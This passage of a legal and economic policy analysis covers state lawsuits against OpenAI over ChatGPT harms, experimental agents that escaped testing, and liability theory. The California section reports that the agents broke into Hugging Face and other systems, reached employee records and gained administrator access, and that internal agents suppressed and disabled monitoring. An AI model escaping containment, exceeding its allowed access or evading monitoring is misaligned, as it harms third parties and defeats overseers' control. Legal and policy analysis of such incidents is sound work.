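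The borrowing also helps OpenAI argue, as Johnson & Johnson successfully did in Oklahoma, that the state's nuisance claim is really a product liability claim. Florida's complaint supports that argument by using the same facts to allege a defective design, a failure to warn and a nuisance. Uthmeier's best answer is that product liability law compensates for past injuries, whereas nuisance law can end a continuing danger. But he weakens that answer by also asking OpenAI to cover the costs that the harms have already imposed on the state and its residents, which looks like a request for damages.

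### The orders, the money and Sam Altman

Uthmeier wants a finding that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" is a public nuisance. An order ending the nuisance as he describes it would remove ChatGPT from the state, but the specific orders he requests are much narrower. OpenAI would have to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental notice and consent, and stop misrepresenting or failing to warn of ChatGPT's risks. The orders he requests don't specify any change to how ChatGPT answers suicidal or violent users, although those conversations are central to his case.

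Uthmeier wants money to abate the nuisance as well as damages, but the largest sums may come from the consumer protection counts. Florida's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a company acts willfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reported that Uthmeier was threatening penalties in the billions. Reaching $1 billion would take 100,000 violations at the maximum penalty. He alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and one violation for each of 20,000 children would total $200 million at that rate.

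Florida names Altman personally in every count except misrepresentation. An executive is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because he runs it, so Florida has to show what he did himself. Uthmeier alleges that Altman directed the safety policies, decided which features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. The last allegation is the most useful to Florida because it concerns a particular decision about the model at issue in the coordinated California cases. Florida attributes no act to him in the nuisance count itself. Altman lives in California, so he can also dispute whether a Florida court has jurisdiction over him. The company could carry out any abatement order without him as a defendant, so suing him mostly adds a second source of money and some pressure to settle.

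OpenAI responded that it keeps updating ChatGPT's training to recognize distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real-world help, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* noted that Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of the company in April. A conviction would give the nuisance claim a basis in unlawful conduct separate from the other nine counts.

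### California and the escaped agents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents, running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

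*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents involving the open-source code distributor RubyGems, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI.

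OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure doesn't show how serious each incident was, and the state has had trouble finding out. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, and he complains that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Bonta blames how OpenAI ran the tests. He alleges that when OpenAI experiments with new models, it deliberately omits or removes protections that its public models have. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. His nuisance claim relies on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorized public officials abate a public nuisance. A second claim, under the state's unfair competition law, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tests.

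OpenAI objects that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying and disclosing such behavior (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

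OpenAI is right that it isn't alone, but this does little for its defense, because a company whose competitors also lose control of their agents has more reason to expect that its own will escape. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over similar incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that case, alleges, for example, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

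| Question | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| What conduct is the nuisance? | Offering and marketing ChatGPT | Testing experimental agents without enough safeguards |
| Whose right? | The public's health, safety and peace | The public's reliance on secure computer systems |
| Did OpenAI know? | It knew or should have known | It knew the models were dangerous |
| Who comes between OpenAI and the harm? | Users who hurt themselves or others | Nobody |
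| Immunity and speech defenses | Likely to be central | Hard to raise |
| Main remedies | Damages, money for abatement, penalties, warnings, limits on children's data | Abatement, changes to testing, penalties, giving up profits |

### Harm before any product exists

California's claim avoids several problems that have defeated other governments. OpenAI designed the tests, removed the protections and was supposed to contain the agents. It therefore had more control over the danger than paint makers had over paint already on people's walls, and enough during the attacks to satisfy even Rhode Island's test. No user asked the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI can say that the agents acted against its instructions, but software, like an escaped animal, isn't a person whose free choice can break the chain of causation.

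Section 230 has no obvious role because the claims don't seek to hold OpenAI liable for publishing what someone else wrote. The First Amendment doesn't protect breaking into a computer. The unfair competition claim does involve OpenAI's public statements about research safety, and the company could argue that they were not advertising and therefore deserve more First Amendment protection. The nuisance claim can survive without those statements.

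The experimental models were also not for sale, so product liability would be a poor fit for a laboratory test that went wrong. That makes it harder for OpenAI to use the Oklahoma argument against California. Nuisance law, however, has long covered dangers that escape from a defendant's own operations, such as smoke from a medieval lime pit. The California suit applies that idea to the development of a model before its release.

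California's proof of knowledge is less certain, because the state's lead paint ruling requires actual knowledge of the danger. Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he alleges that it knew the tested models could behave destructively. But missing a warning sign shows carelessness rather than knowledge, and OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face attack until the victim reported it. The state's better argument is that OpenAI knew about the hazard even if it didn't know about the particular attack, and the paint makers lost on similar reasoning.

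### Whose right did the agents violate?

The break-in at Hugging Face's servers is a private wrong that the company can sue over. Under Rhode Island's reasoning, even 80 private wrongs would not add up to a public wrong. Bonta responds that an escaped agent threatens any computer connected to the internet, so governments, businesses and ordinary people have to pay to defend themselves against OpenAI's experiments.

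*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) cites an NPR report that the state fears interference with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions." The public shares an interest in those, but the argument concerns what agents might do later, a weakness it shares with Chicago's argument about the threat of gun crime.

The state would do better to focus on shared resources that the agents have already reached. Many applications depend on public code databases, and millions of people use Wikipedia. If the agents' activity made services like these unavailable or unreliable, the state could compare the disruption to a blocked road. California's broad statutory definition of a public nuisance also helps. However, some of the systems were in Australia and Germany, and a California judge will want evidence of how Californians were affected.

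### Is there still something to abate?

The Hugging Face attack ended in July, so OpenAI can argue that nothing remains to abate. Bonta describes a continuing threat and can point to the number of incidents. Boone reported that the complaint also cites OpenAI's statement in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both suggest that better safeguards may not keep up with more capable models.

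*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. The company can cite the pause as evidence that it stops when it sees a danger. Bonta can answer that six days is a short time to fix a problem that had occurred more than 80 times. The state will need OpenAI's internal records from October and November to show whether agents kept escaping after the new safeguards.

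Even if the attacks have stopped, a court could order OpenAI to find and delete any data the agents copied, or to pay for repairs to systems they left vulnerable. Under the lead paint ruling, an abatement fund could not repay Hugging Face for work it has already finished. Smalley reported that California also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost, a remedy that would come under the unfair competition law.

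The total penalty would depend on how a judge counts violations. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so 80 losses of control would add up to $400,000 if each counted once. Headwaters Wire also reported that the agents took about 17,600 separate actions against Hugging Face. If each of those counted as a violation, the total would be $88 million. Boone reported that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices, but experimental models that nobody had bought earned nothing directly. An expert would have to estimate how much money the lax testing saved OpenAI or how much sooner it let the company sell a later model.

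### A judge in the laboratory

California's most important demand is that OpenAI change how it tests models, but a court may be poorly equipped to design that change. Biedscheid would not appoint a monitor even for Meta's platforms. Frontier model testing is harder to supervise than a notification schedule because a rule written for one model may be useless for the next.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. The Huntington plaintiffs similarly measured opioid distributors against the distributors' own order limits. A judge could order OpenAI to follow its policy, but OpenAI could then rewrite the policy to promise less unless the order fixed its terms.

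An order could also avoid engineering details. For example, it might require OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the public internet unless an outside auditor approved the test, stop a test when an agent left its environment, and tell affected organizations and the state within a few days. These requirements are easy to check, while an order that only forbade further escapes would be much harder to enforce fairly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If that is the best method available, a judge can require companies to use it but can't make it reliable.

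The order would bind only OpenAI, while its rivals continued testing under their own rules. Congress could also end the case by passing the Obernolte and Trahan draft, if the final wording covered nuisance claims. Florida could argue that its suit is about deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. California could hardly make that argument, because its whole theory concerns development.

### The states that chose consumer protection

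Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, describes these as consumer protection suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they share lawyers and long identical passages, and mainly allege that OpenAI broke its promises about safety, especially those it made to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Any nuisance claim would be secondary to those two allegations.

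The harms, which include suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, are much the same as in Florida's case. But a state suing for deception doesn't have to show that these harms violated a public right. Its evidence is what OpenAI told the public, such as the ages for which it said its app was suitable. *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, so they may get much of what Florida wants without proving a nuisance.

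Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states are using a consumer protection approach that won $942 million from Meta. That overstates what consumer law achieved in New Mexico, where more than half of the money came from the nuisance claim. The 2023 litigation against Meta also began with 42 attorneys general, which gave the states far more leverage than eight have now. In its reply, OpenAI stresses the teenage protections it introduced in August and asks for rules that apply to the whole industry.

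Deception is a weaker theory for claims about the escaped agents, because an organization whose computers they entered was not necessarily an OpenAI customer and may never have read the company's assurances about testing. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which makes its suit the closest to California's. A coalition of attorneys general that wrote to OpenAI about the July incident cited data privacy laws as well as consumer protection laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Privacy law could cover the employee records but not an intrusion that exposed no personal information.

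West Virginia may be the most promising of the eight for a nuisance claim, because its attorney general could cite the Fourth Circuit's ruling in the Huntington opioid case.

Judge Schulman coordinates the private suits in California, but no single judge will coordinate Florida's case with the other eight. Uthmeier disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move his case to federal court. Nine state courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September 2026, and American courts will not have to follow the result.

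## How liability changes what AI companies do

The states suing OpenAI want it to take more care, and many of the families suing it hope a large verdict would make it do so. Economists expect a company to take a precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids. Courts define negligence by a similar comparison. In a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

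Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* why liability should lead companies to take the right amount of care. Suppose an accident causes harm *h* and happens with probability *p(x)* when a company spends *x* on care. The best amount for society minimizes the total, *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* after every accident, so its expected cost equals that total. Under negligence, a company that spends the best amount owes no damages, so it has no reason to spend more or less. Both results assume that every victim sues and that the company can pay.

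### The price of a filter

In an invented example, a lab's image model makes 20,000 sexual pictures of real people a year without their consent, and each does $2,000 of harm on average. A filter that checks finished pictures would stop 18,000 of them, preventing $36 million of harm a year. It would cost $6 million a year, including the loss of customers who leave because it also blocks some lawful pictures. A court applying Hand's formula would therefore find a lab without the filter negligent.

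But most victims will not sue. Some never learn that the picture exists, others cannot tell which model made it, and a lawyer would cost more than the $2,000 each could win. If 2 percent sue and win, the lab pays 400 people a total of $800,000 a year, so it saves $5.2 million by negligently leaving out the filter. The filter is cheaper only if more than 15 percent of victims sue and win.

| What the lab expects | Yearly cost without the filter | Yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice |
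|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim sues | $40 million | $6 million | Filter |
| 2 percent sue | $0.8 million | $6 million | No filter |
| 2 percent sue and each wins 50 times the harm | $40 million | $6 million | Filter |
| 2 percent sue, and the state collects $1,000 per picture | $20.8 million | $8 million | Filter |
| 2 percent sue, and a judge will order the filter in three years | $0.8 million until the order | $6 million | No filter until the order |

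Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If only a share *q* of victims collect, each should receive *h*/*q*, which here means 50 times the harm, *h*. American courts can award punitive damages, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution.

A penalty for each picture avoids that difficulty because the state, as a single plaintiff, can count every picture in the lab's logs. In this example, a penalty of about $290 per picture would be enough if the state were certain to sue, and about $580 if the chance were one in two.

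An abatement order that only requires the filter is a weak deterrent. The lab saves $18 million by waiting three years, pays $2.4 million in private suits, and then adds the filter it should have had from the start. If the judge also makes the lab pay $400 per picture to find and remove copies, the 60,000 pictures made in the meantime cost it $24 million, which is more than it saved by waiting.

A penalty can also be too high. Minnesota's law on undressing tools allows up to $500,000 per violation. At the maximum, the 2,000 pictures the filter misses could cost the lab $1 billion, and it would do better to stop offering edits to photographs of people. Negligence can leave liability too low. Once the lab installs the filter, it owes nothing for those 2,000 pictures, although they do $4 million of harm, so the rule gives it no reason to consider whether the feature is worth offering. Shavell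 notes that the same gap affects anything courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. How fast a lab builds its next model is also hard for courts to include.

### Where a regulator does better

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four things that decide whether lawsuits or rules control a risk better: who knows more about it, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI companies know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors lawsuits. But it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, which makes victims less likely to sue and favors rules. In New Mexico's case against Meta, for example, nobody could say which teenagers' problems social media had caused.

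A company's inability to pay matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a company with $500 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $500,000 a year. It would turn down a $5 million precaution that halved the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $25 million of expected harm.

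In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), a company with assets *y* chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *p(x)* is the probability of harm, *q* is the probability of being sued for it, and *h* is the size of the harm. The company spends too little on care whenever *q* is below 1 or its assets are smaller than the harm. A regulator's standard doesn't depend on *q* or *y*, but the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is. It therefore sets one standard for all, and the safest companies spend too much while the most dangerous spend too little. Using liability and regulation together is usually best. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because the threat of suits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. If the threat is too weak to do that, regulation alone works equally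 well.

An attorney general's nuisance suit fixes one of these weaknesses, since a single plaintiff can act for thousands of people who would never sue, but it doesn't help when the defendant can't pay. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. By the estimates Shavell cites, the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, though it spends nothing until harm occurs.

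### Cigarettes after the settlement

Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, estimated how the 45-cent price rise that followed the settlement would affect smoking. Earlier research suggested that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 4 percent, so they expected this rise of about 20 percent to cut sales by about 8 percent. The 1999 figures showed a fall of roughly 6.5 percent. They projected that smoking would eventually drop by 11 to 13 percent, with nine tenths of the effect coming from price and the rest from antismoking campaigns funded by the settlement.

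They assumed the advertising limits would have no effect, because billboards and transit advertisements had made up only 6.3 percent of the industry's promotional spending and the companies could move that money elsewhere. Massachusetts had hired them as experts in its tobacco case, but they were more skeptical of these conduct terms than a state's lawyers would have been.

Later studies found that the 1998 tobacco settlement reduced smoking less than projected. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking* examined records of 10 million births between January 1996 and February 2000. After allowing for the existing downward trend, it found that smoking during pregnancy fell by much less than the 7 to 21 percent implied by earlier estimates. Capehart (2001), in *Trends in the Cigarette Industry After the Master Settlement Agreement*, also found that higher prices had reduced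 consumption by less than expected.

The tobacco settlement reduced harm mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. Higher prices would work badly for chatbots. Every cigarette does some damage, so selling fewer helps, but most conversations with ChatGPT hurt nobody. An AI company that raised subscription prices to pay for a settlement would lose customers without making the dangerous conversations any safer.

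### Purdue's rivals

When only one company is sued, its competitors can replace the marketing it cuts, as happened with opioids. Kentucky sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in 2007 and settled in December 2015. David Tan and Nicole West compared what drug companies spent on food and drink for doctors during sales visits before and after the settlement. According to the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study in 2023, Purdue's spending to promote OxyContin fell from $1.5 million in 2014 and 2015 to $54,000 in the next two years, while its competitors' spending rose from $911,000 to $2.4 million. The lawsuit shifted spending from Purdue to its competitors but hardly changed the total, which was about $2.4 million in each period.

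Tan and West linked payment records for more than 600,000 prescribers to data on their prescriptions and their patients' health. According to UW Foster School of Business' *New Research*, the increase was concentrated among doctors who prescribed OxyContin or whom Purdue had previously visited. The rivals were just as active in counties with many overdose deaths as elsewhere. Meals are an incomplete measure of marketing, however. *The Detailing Margin* (Staiger, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 40 percent of the Massachusetts doctors whom Purdue's representatives visited had received a reportable payment from the company that year.

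Staiger and her co-authors linked Purdue's records of sales visits to Medicare claims from 2006 to 2018 and compared doctors who received many visits with those who received few. Frequent visits raised prescriptions of Purdue's opioids by 11 percent, and falls and fractures among patients rose by 22 percent. The visits may partly have followed the prescriptions, since representatives had reason to return to doctors who were already prescribing more. Staiger and her co-authors treat that cycle as part of the effect of marketing. They could do the study only because Massachusetts had sued Purdue in 2018 and forced it to disclose more than 150,000 visits.

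Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018 and cut its sales force by more than half, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. By then a federal judge in Cleveland was pressing the industry to settle. Purdue said it had decided independently of any litigation, but Richard Ausness, a law professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Drugmakers Scale Back Marketing of Opioids* (2018), thought the judge's efforts had played a part. Records of Purdue's sales visits in Massachusetts don't fully support either explanation. The visits peaked at more than 2,000 a month in 2011 and had fallen back to their 2007 level by the end of 2017, before the state sued.

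It is also hard to credit the opioid suits with the national decline in prescribing. *Declining but Pronounced State-Level Disparities in Prescription Opioid Distribution* dates the decline from 2011, six years before local governments began suing in large numbers, and lists public awareness and rising deaths among the possible reasons. Lyu, Guy and colleagues (2023) found in *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes* that dispensing was already falling in most states before the 2016 federal prescribing guideline, and fell faster afterward. Tan believes the thousands of later suits did restrain the industry, because they threatened every company at once.

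The DEA could act more directly by shutting suppliers down. Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* studies all 540 publicly reported shutdowns between 2006 and 2014, using variation in when and where they happened. When the agency closed a pharmacy, the county's opioid supply fell by 146 percent of what that pharmacy would have sold, because other pharmacies became more careful. Closing a distributor removed only 38 percent of its supply, because pharmacies found other distributors. For the riskiest pharmacies the figure was 95 percent, because no other distributor would supply them.

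Donahoe estimates that the closures prevented 5,948 drug deaths, and deaths from heroin did not rise. But the agency was slow, reducing the country's opioid supply by only 4 percent during the worst years of prescription abuse, which left much for the later lawsuits to address.

The opioid settlements also restricted some drugs too much. For ten years, distributors must limit each pharmacy's orders based on data about that pharmacy (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A pharmacy can ask for a higher limit, but the decision takes time, and Fortune (2023) reported that patients had to look elsewhere for their daily medicine in the meantime.

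Buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, is the worst example. *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* reports that medication of this type cuts the risk of death by more than half, yet about half of community pharmacies do not stock buprenorphine and one in five refuse to order it. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*, a survey, found that 31.9 percent of respondents had missed doses because of a problem at the pharmacy. Stigma and insurance rules cause some of these problems, but the survey paper still suggests that attorneys general renegotiate the opioid settlements to exempt the drug. An AI company that makes its chatbot too cautious because it fears a verdict could do similar damage.

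### What AI companies changed, and when

AI companies have often tightened their products soon after a lawsuit, but suits, newspaper stories and government inquiries tend to arrive together.

| Change | Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds suicide hotline messages and limits what minors see | October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued the same day | Press coverage of her son's death |
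| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Two Texas families had sued days earlier | Texas attorney general's investigation |
| OpenAI releases parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; Senate hearing |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Announced October 2025 | Several families' cases pending | The same inquiry; a new California law; the GUARD Act |
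| xAI limits image requests on X to subscribers | January 8, 2026 | None reported yet | Worldwide press; foreign regulators |
| xAI blocks revealing edits of real people in some places | January 15, 2026 | First suits that month | California investigation; Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok |

The lawsuit mattered most in OpenAI's case. The company described its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued and released the controls about five weeks later. In mid-September it also announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and a system to estimate users' ages. The suit also caused much of the press coverage that followed, because the complaint quoted Adam Raine's conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI might have built the controls eventually, but their timing is hard to explain without the lawsuit.

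Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors is much harder to attribute to any one cause. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge let her case proceed. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. California had signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. The company would probably have acted even if one of these pressures had been missing.

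Lawsuits had little to do with xAI's first restriction on Grok, which came before any reported suit. Governments abroad could block Grok within days, whereas no American judge had ruled on the merits of a Grok suit eleven months later. Still, xAI could foresee being sued, and fear of damages may have influenced it. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI, which withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update because users and its own staff could see the problem. The Raines sued four months later.

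By June 2026, more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone, Stan reported. Their effect on the industry depends on who else gets sued. Tan saw industry-wide caution in the later opioid cases, but in the earlier one he measured substitution, as rival drug companies took over Purdue's doctors. Similarly, if only OpenAI restricts romantic or flattering chatbots, teenagers who want one can go to a smaller company that nobody has sued.

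### Defendants that can't pay or can't be reached

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The company said the service would keep running and users' data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

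A bankruptcy filing pauses most suits against the company. Families with injury claims are usually paid after lenders with collateral, and they share what is left with the company's other creditors. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often take the business without the old claims. The suits may not have caused this bankruptcy, but the case illustrates Shavell's problem of the defendant that cannot pay. The Los Angeles social media verdict was $6 million, and about five verdicts of that size would use up the entire bid before lenders or lawyers were paid.

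Shavell suggests minimum asset requirements for risky activities, and liability for a richer party that has some control over the company. Garcia took the second approach in suing Google. If other courts let such claims proceed, a large company that supplies a smaller one has a reason to check what the smaller company does with the model.

Liability insurers could provide some of the supervision. If an insurer can see how careful a company is, it can charge careless companies more, which gives them a reason to take care, as the threat of damages does. If it can't, it will usually sell only partial cover. Some insurers are withdrawing cover instead. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, has offered insurers wording that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. W.R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover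 managers' and professionals' mistakes. A large lab can absorb the loss of cover, and may become more careful because of it. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model may be unable to pay damages if it is sued.

Open-weight models leave a different gap in liability. Many victims will never learn which model made a picture, and several of the strongest downloadable models come from Chinese companies that may have few assets in the United States. In the filter example, the share of victims who collect would be close to zero. A verdict that makes hosted models stricter also gives some users a reason to switch to downloadable ones. Those users are likely to be the most determined, so the drop in harm on the hosted service will overstate the drop in harm overall.

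### Records that become evidence

A company can also face more liability because it found out what is wrong with its product, as Meta's internal research and California's actual-knowledge rule show. A lab's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it not to measure how many users discuss suicide, or not to put the results in an email.

Federal courts and most states do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof that a company was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. But the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability for defective products. The Raines may therefore be able to show a jury OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design existed.

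Internal safety research has no equally broad protection, and giving it one would make evidence of harm harder to obtain. Without the files that Massachusetts forced Purdue to hand over, researchers could not have shown what the company's sales visits did to patients. A duty to test would work better than secrecy. Courts already require drug makers to test their products and watch for new dangers after the sale. If the law treats a failure to look for dangers as negligence, a company gains less by avoiding the evidence. A legislature could also lower penalties for companies that find a danger themselves, report it quickly and fix it.

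### The argument over regulating by lawsuit

Defenders of liability say it adapts to new technology faster than legislatures do. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the example of cars. Injured drivers could generally sue only the dealer who had sold the car until 1916, when a New York court allowed suits against the manufacturer in *MacPherson v. Buick*. Later judges developed strict liability in response to mass production. Sharkey argues that suits over AI would likewise draw out information that regulators need. She wants AI, like medicines, to be subject to both safety reviews before release and suits afterward.

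Sharkey also thinks a company can be responsible for what others add to its product. In a maritime case, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a bare turbine could owe a duty to warn about asbestos parts that someone else fitted later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might have to issue warnings or build in safeguards once it learns that people are retraining the model on child abuse material. This is one of the few theories that could apply to downloadable models, but it would affect future versions more than copies already on people's computers.

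Critics object to courts and states making the rules. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) accepts that the suit against Character.AI was justified, but argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set standards for models that keep changing. It reports more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states, and warns that large labs could afford to comply with fifty different sets of rules while small ones could not. The nuisance cases support the concern about variation, because the same claim over the same product might succeed in New Mexico and fail in Ohio, and a company can't easily run a different model in each state.

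The tobacco settlement is the critics' main example. Viscusi and Hersch, who study the economics of risk, describe it as in effect a tax and a set of regulations that lawyers negotiated without a legislature. The settlement paid billions of dollars to plaintiffs' lawyers working for a share of the proceeds, and led others to ask for billions rather than millions. Their chapter *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* adds that its terms may have weakened competition among cigarette companies. Lawyers paid this way also prefer defendants with money, who may not be the most dangerous. OpenAI is a better target for them than the anonymous operator of an undressing site, however much harm the site does. But many states could not afford to fight such companies without these lawyers. Viscusi and Hersch also trace the Food and Drug Administration's authority over cigarettes, which Congress granted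 in 2009, to the failed attempt to turn the tobacco deal into law, so litigation eventually helped produce ordinary regulation.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make the economic case against relying on courts. Judges and juries make mistakes, so a careful company can still lose, and that risk keeps some useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose setting safety standards in advance, so that meeting the standard would block a suit in some situations and reduce the damages in others. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, favors something similar as a compromise and compares the present system to a casino in which a few lucky plaintiffs win fortunes. He would rather have AI companies and their business customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms.

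A reader replied to Ball that contracts cannot protect people who never signed one. A woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image generator has no agreement with its maker, and letting her bear the loss is also a policy choice. The maker could have prevented the loss far more cheaply than she could. Ball's proposal includes some compensation for bystanders, but the maker would still have little reason to be generous to someone who takes no part in the negotiation.

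Only some claims pay victims, though defenders of liability also cite compensation as a benefit. Private suits do pay them, but in the filter example those suits had the least effect on the lab. State penalties had a much greater effect, but the money goes to the government. An abatement fund pays for repairs, and individuals may never receive any of it. A state that wants to deter a company and compensate its victims will usually need more than one kind of claim.

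### Which remedy suits which stage

| Stage | What the company can do | Legal pressure that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out sexual images and other dangerous material | Rules that apply before release, with negligence claims behind them | Orders made after release come too late for downloaded copies |
| Testing before release | Look for known dangers and delay a model that fails | A legal duty to test, checked by outsiders | One standard for every company, which soon goes out of date |
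| Filters | Block requests and finished outputs | A penalty for each unlawful output | Large penalties lead companies to block lawful material |
| Monitoring | Review flagged accounts, suspend users, warn victims | An abatement order or settlement with regular audits | Companies may look less closely if the records hurt them |

Courts have the least influence over the choice of training data. By the time a judge rules, the company has trained the model, and retraining it may cost more than anything else in the case. The company decides what to leave out long before anyone is hurt, so only lawsuits it can foresee years ahead affect that choice. A rule that applies before release is therefore more useful than liability for training data, especially for open-weight models.

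Shavell's combination of rules and liability fits testing well. A legislature could require every large lab to test its models for a short list of dangers, such as producing sexual images of children or helping with suicide, and rely on lawsuits to make labs with riskier products do more. Passing the required tests should count in a company's favor without ending the case. If passing ended the case, a lab that discovered a danger outside the list would have no legal reason to fix it.

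Filters can work quickly. Even xAI's crude subscription requirement was followed by a steep drop in sexualized images. A penalty per output works best when the unlawful category is narrow and a company can check for it, as with explicit pictures of identifiable people. It would work badly for harmful advice, because the parties would have to argue over whether each answer was harmful before counting it.

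A company's monitoring needs supervision that continues after the case ends. A single payment does little, because the company can loosen its reviews a year later when nobody is watching. The independent auditor in the states' settlement with Meta is a better model than the self-reporting in New Mexico's order. The opioid distributors' order limits suggest that any such agreement should also require the company to count both the lawful requests it refuses and the unlawful ones it lets through, and should let the parties revise the limits when the company refuses too many lawful requests.
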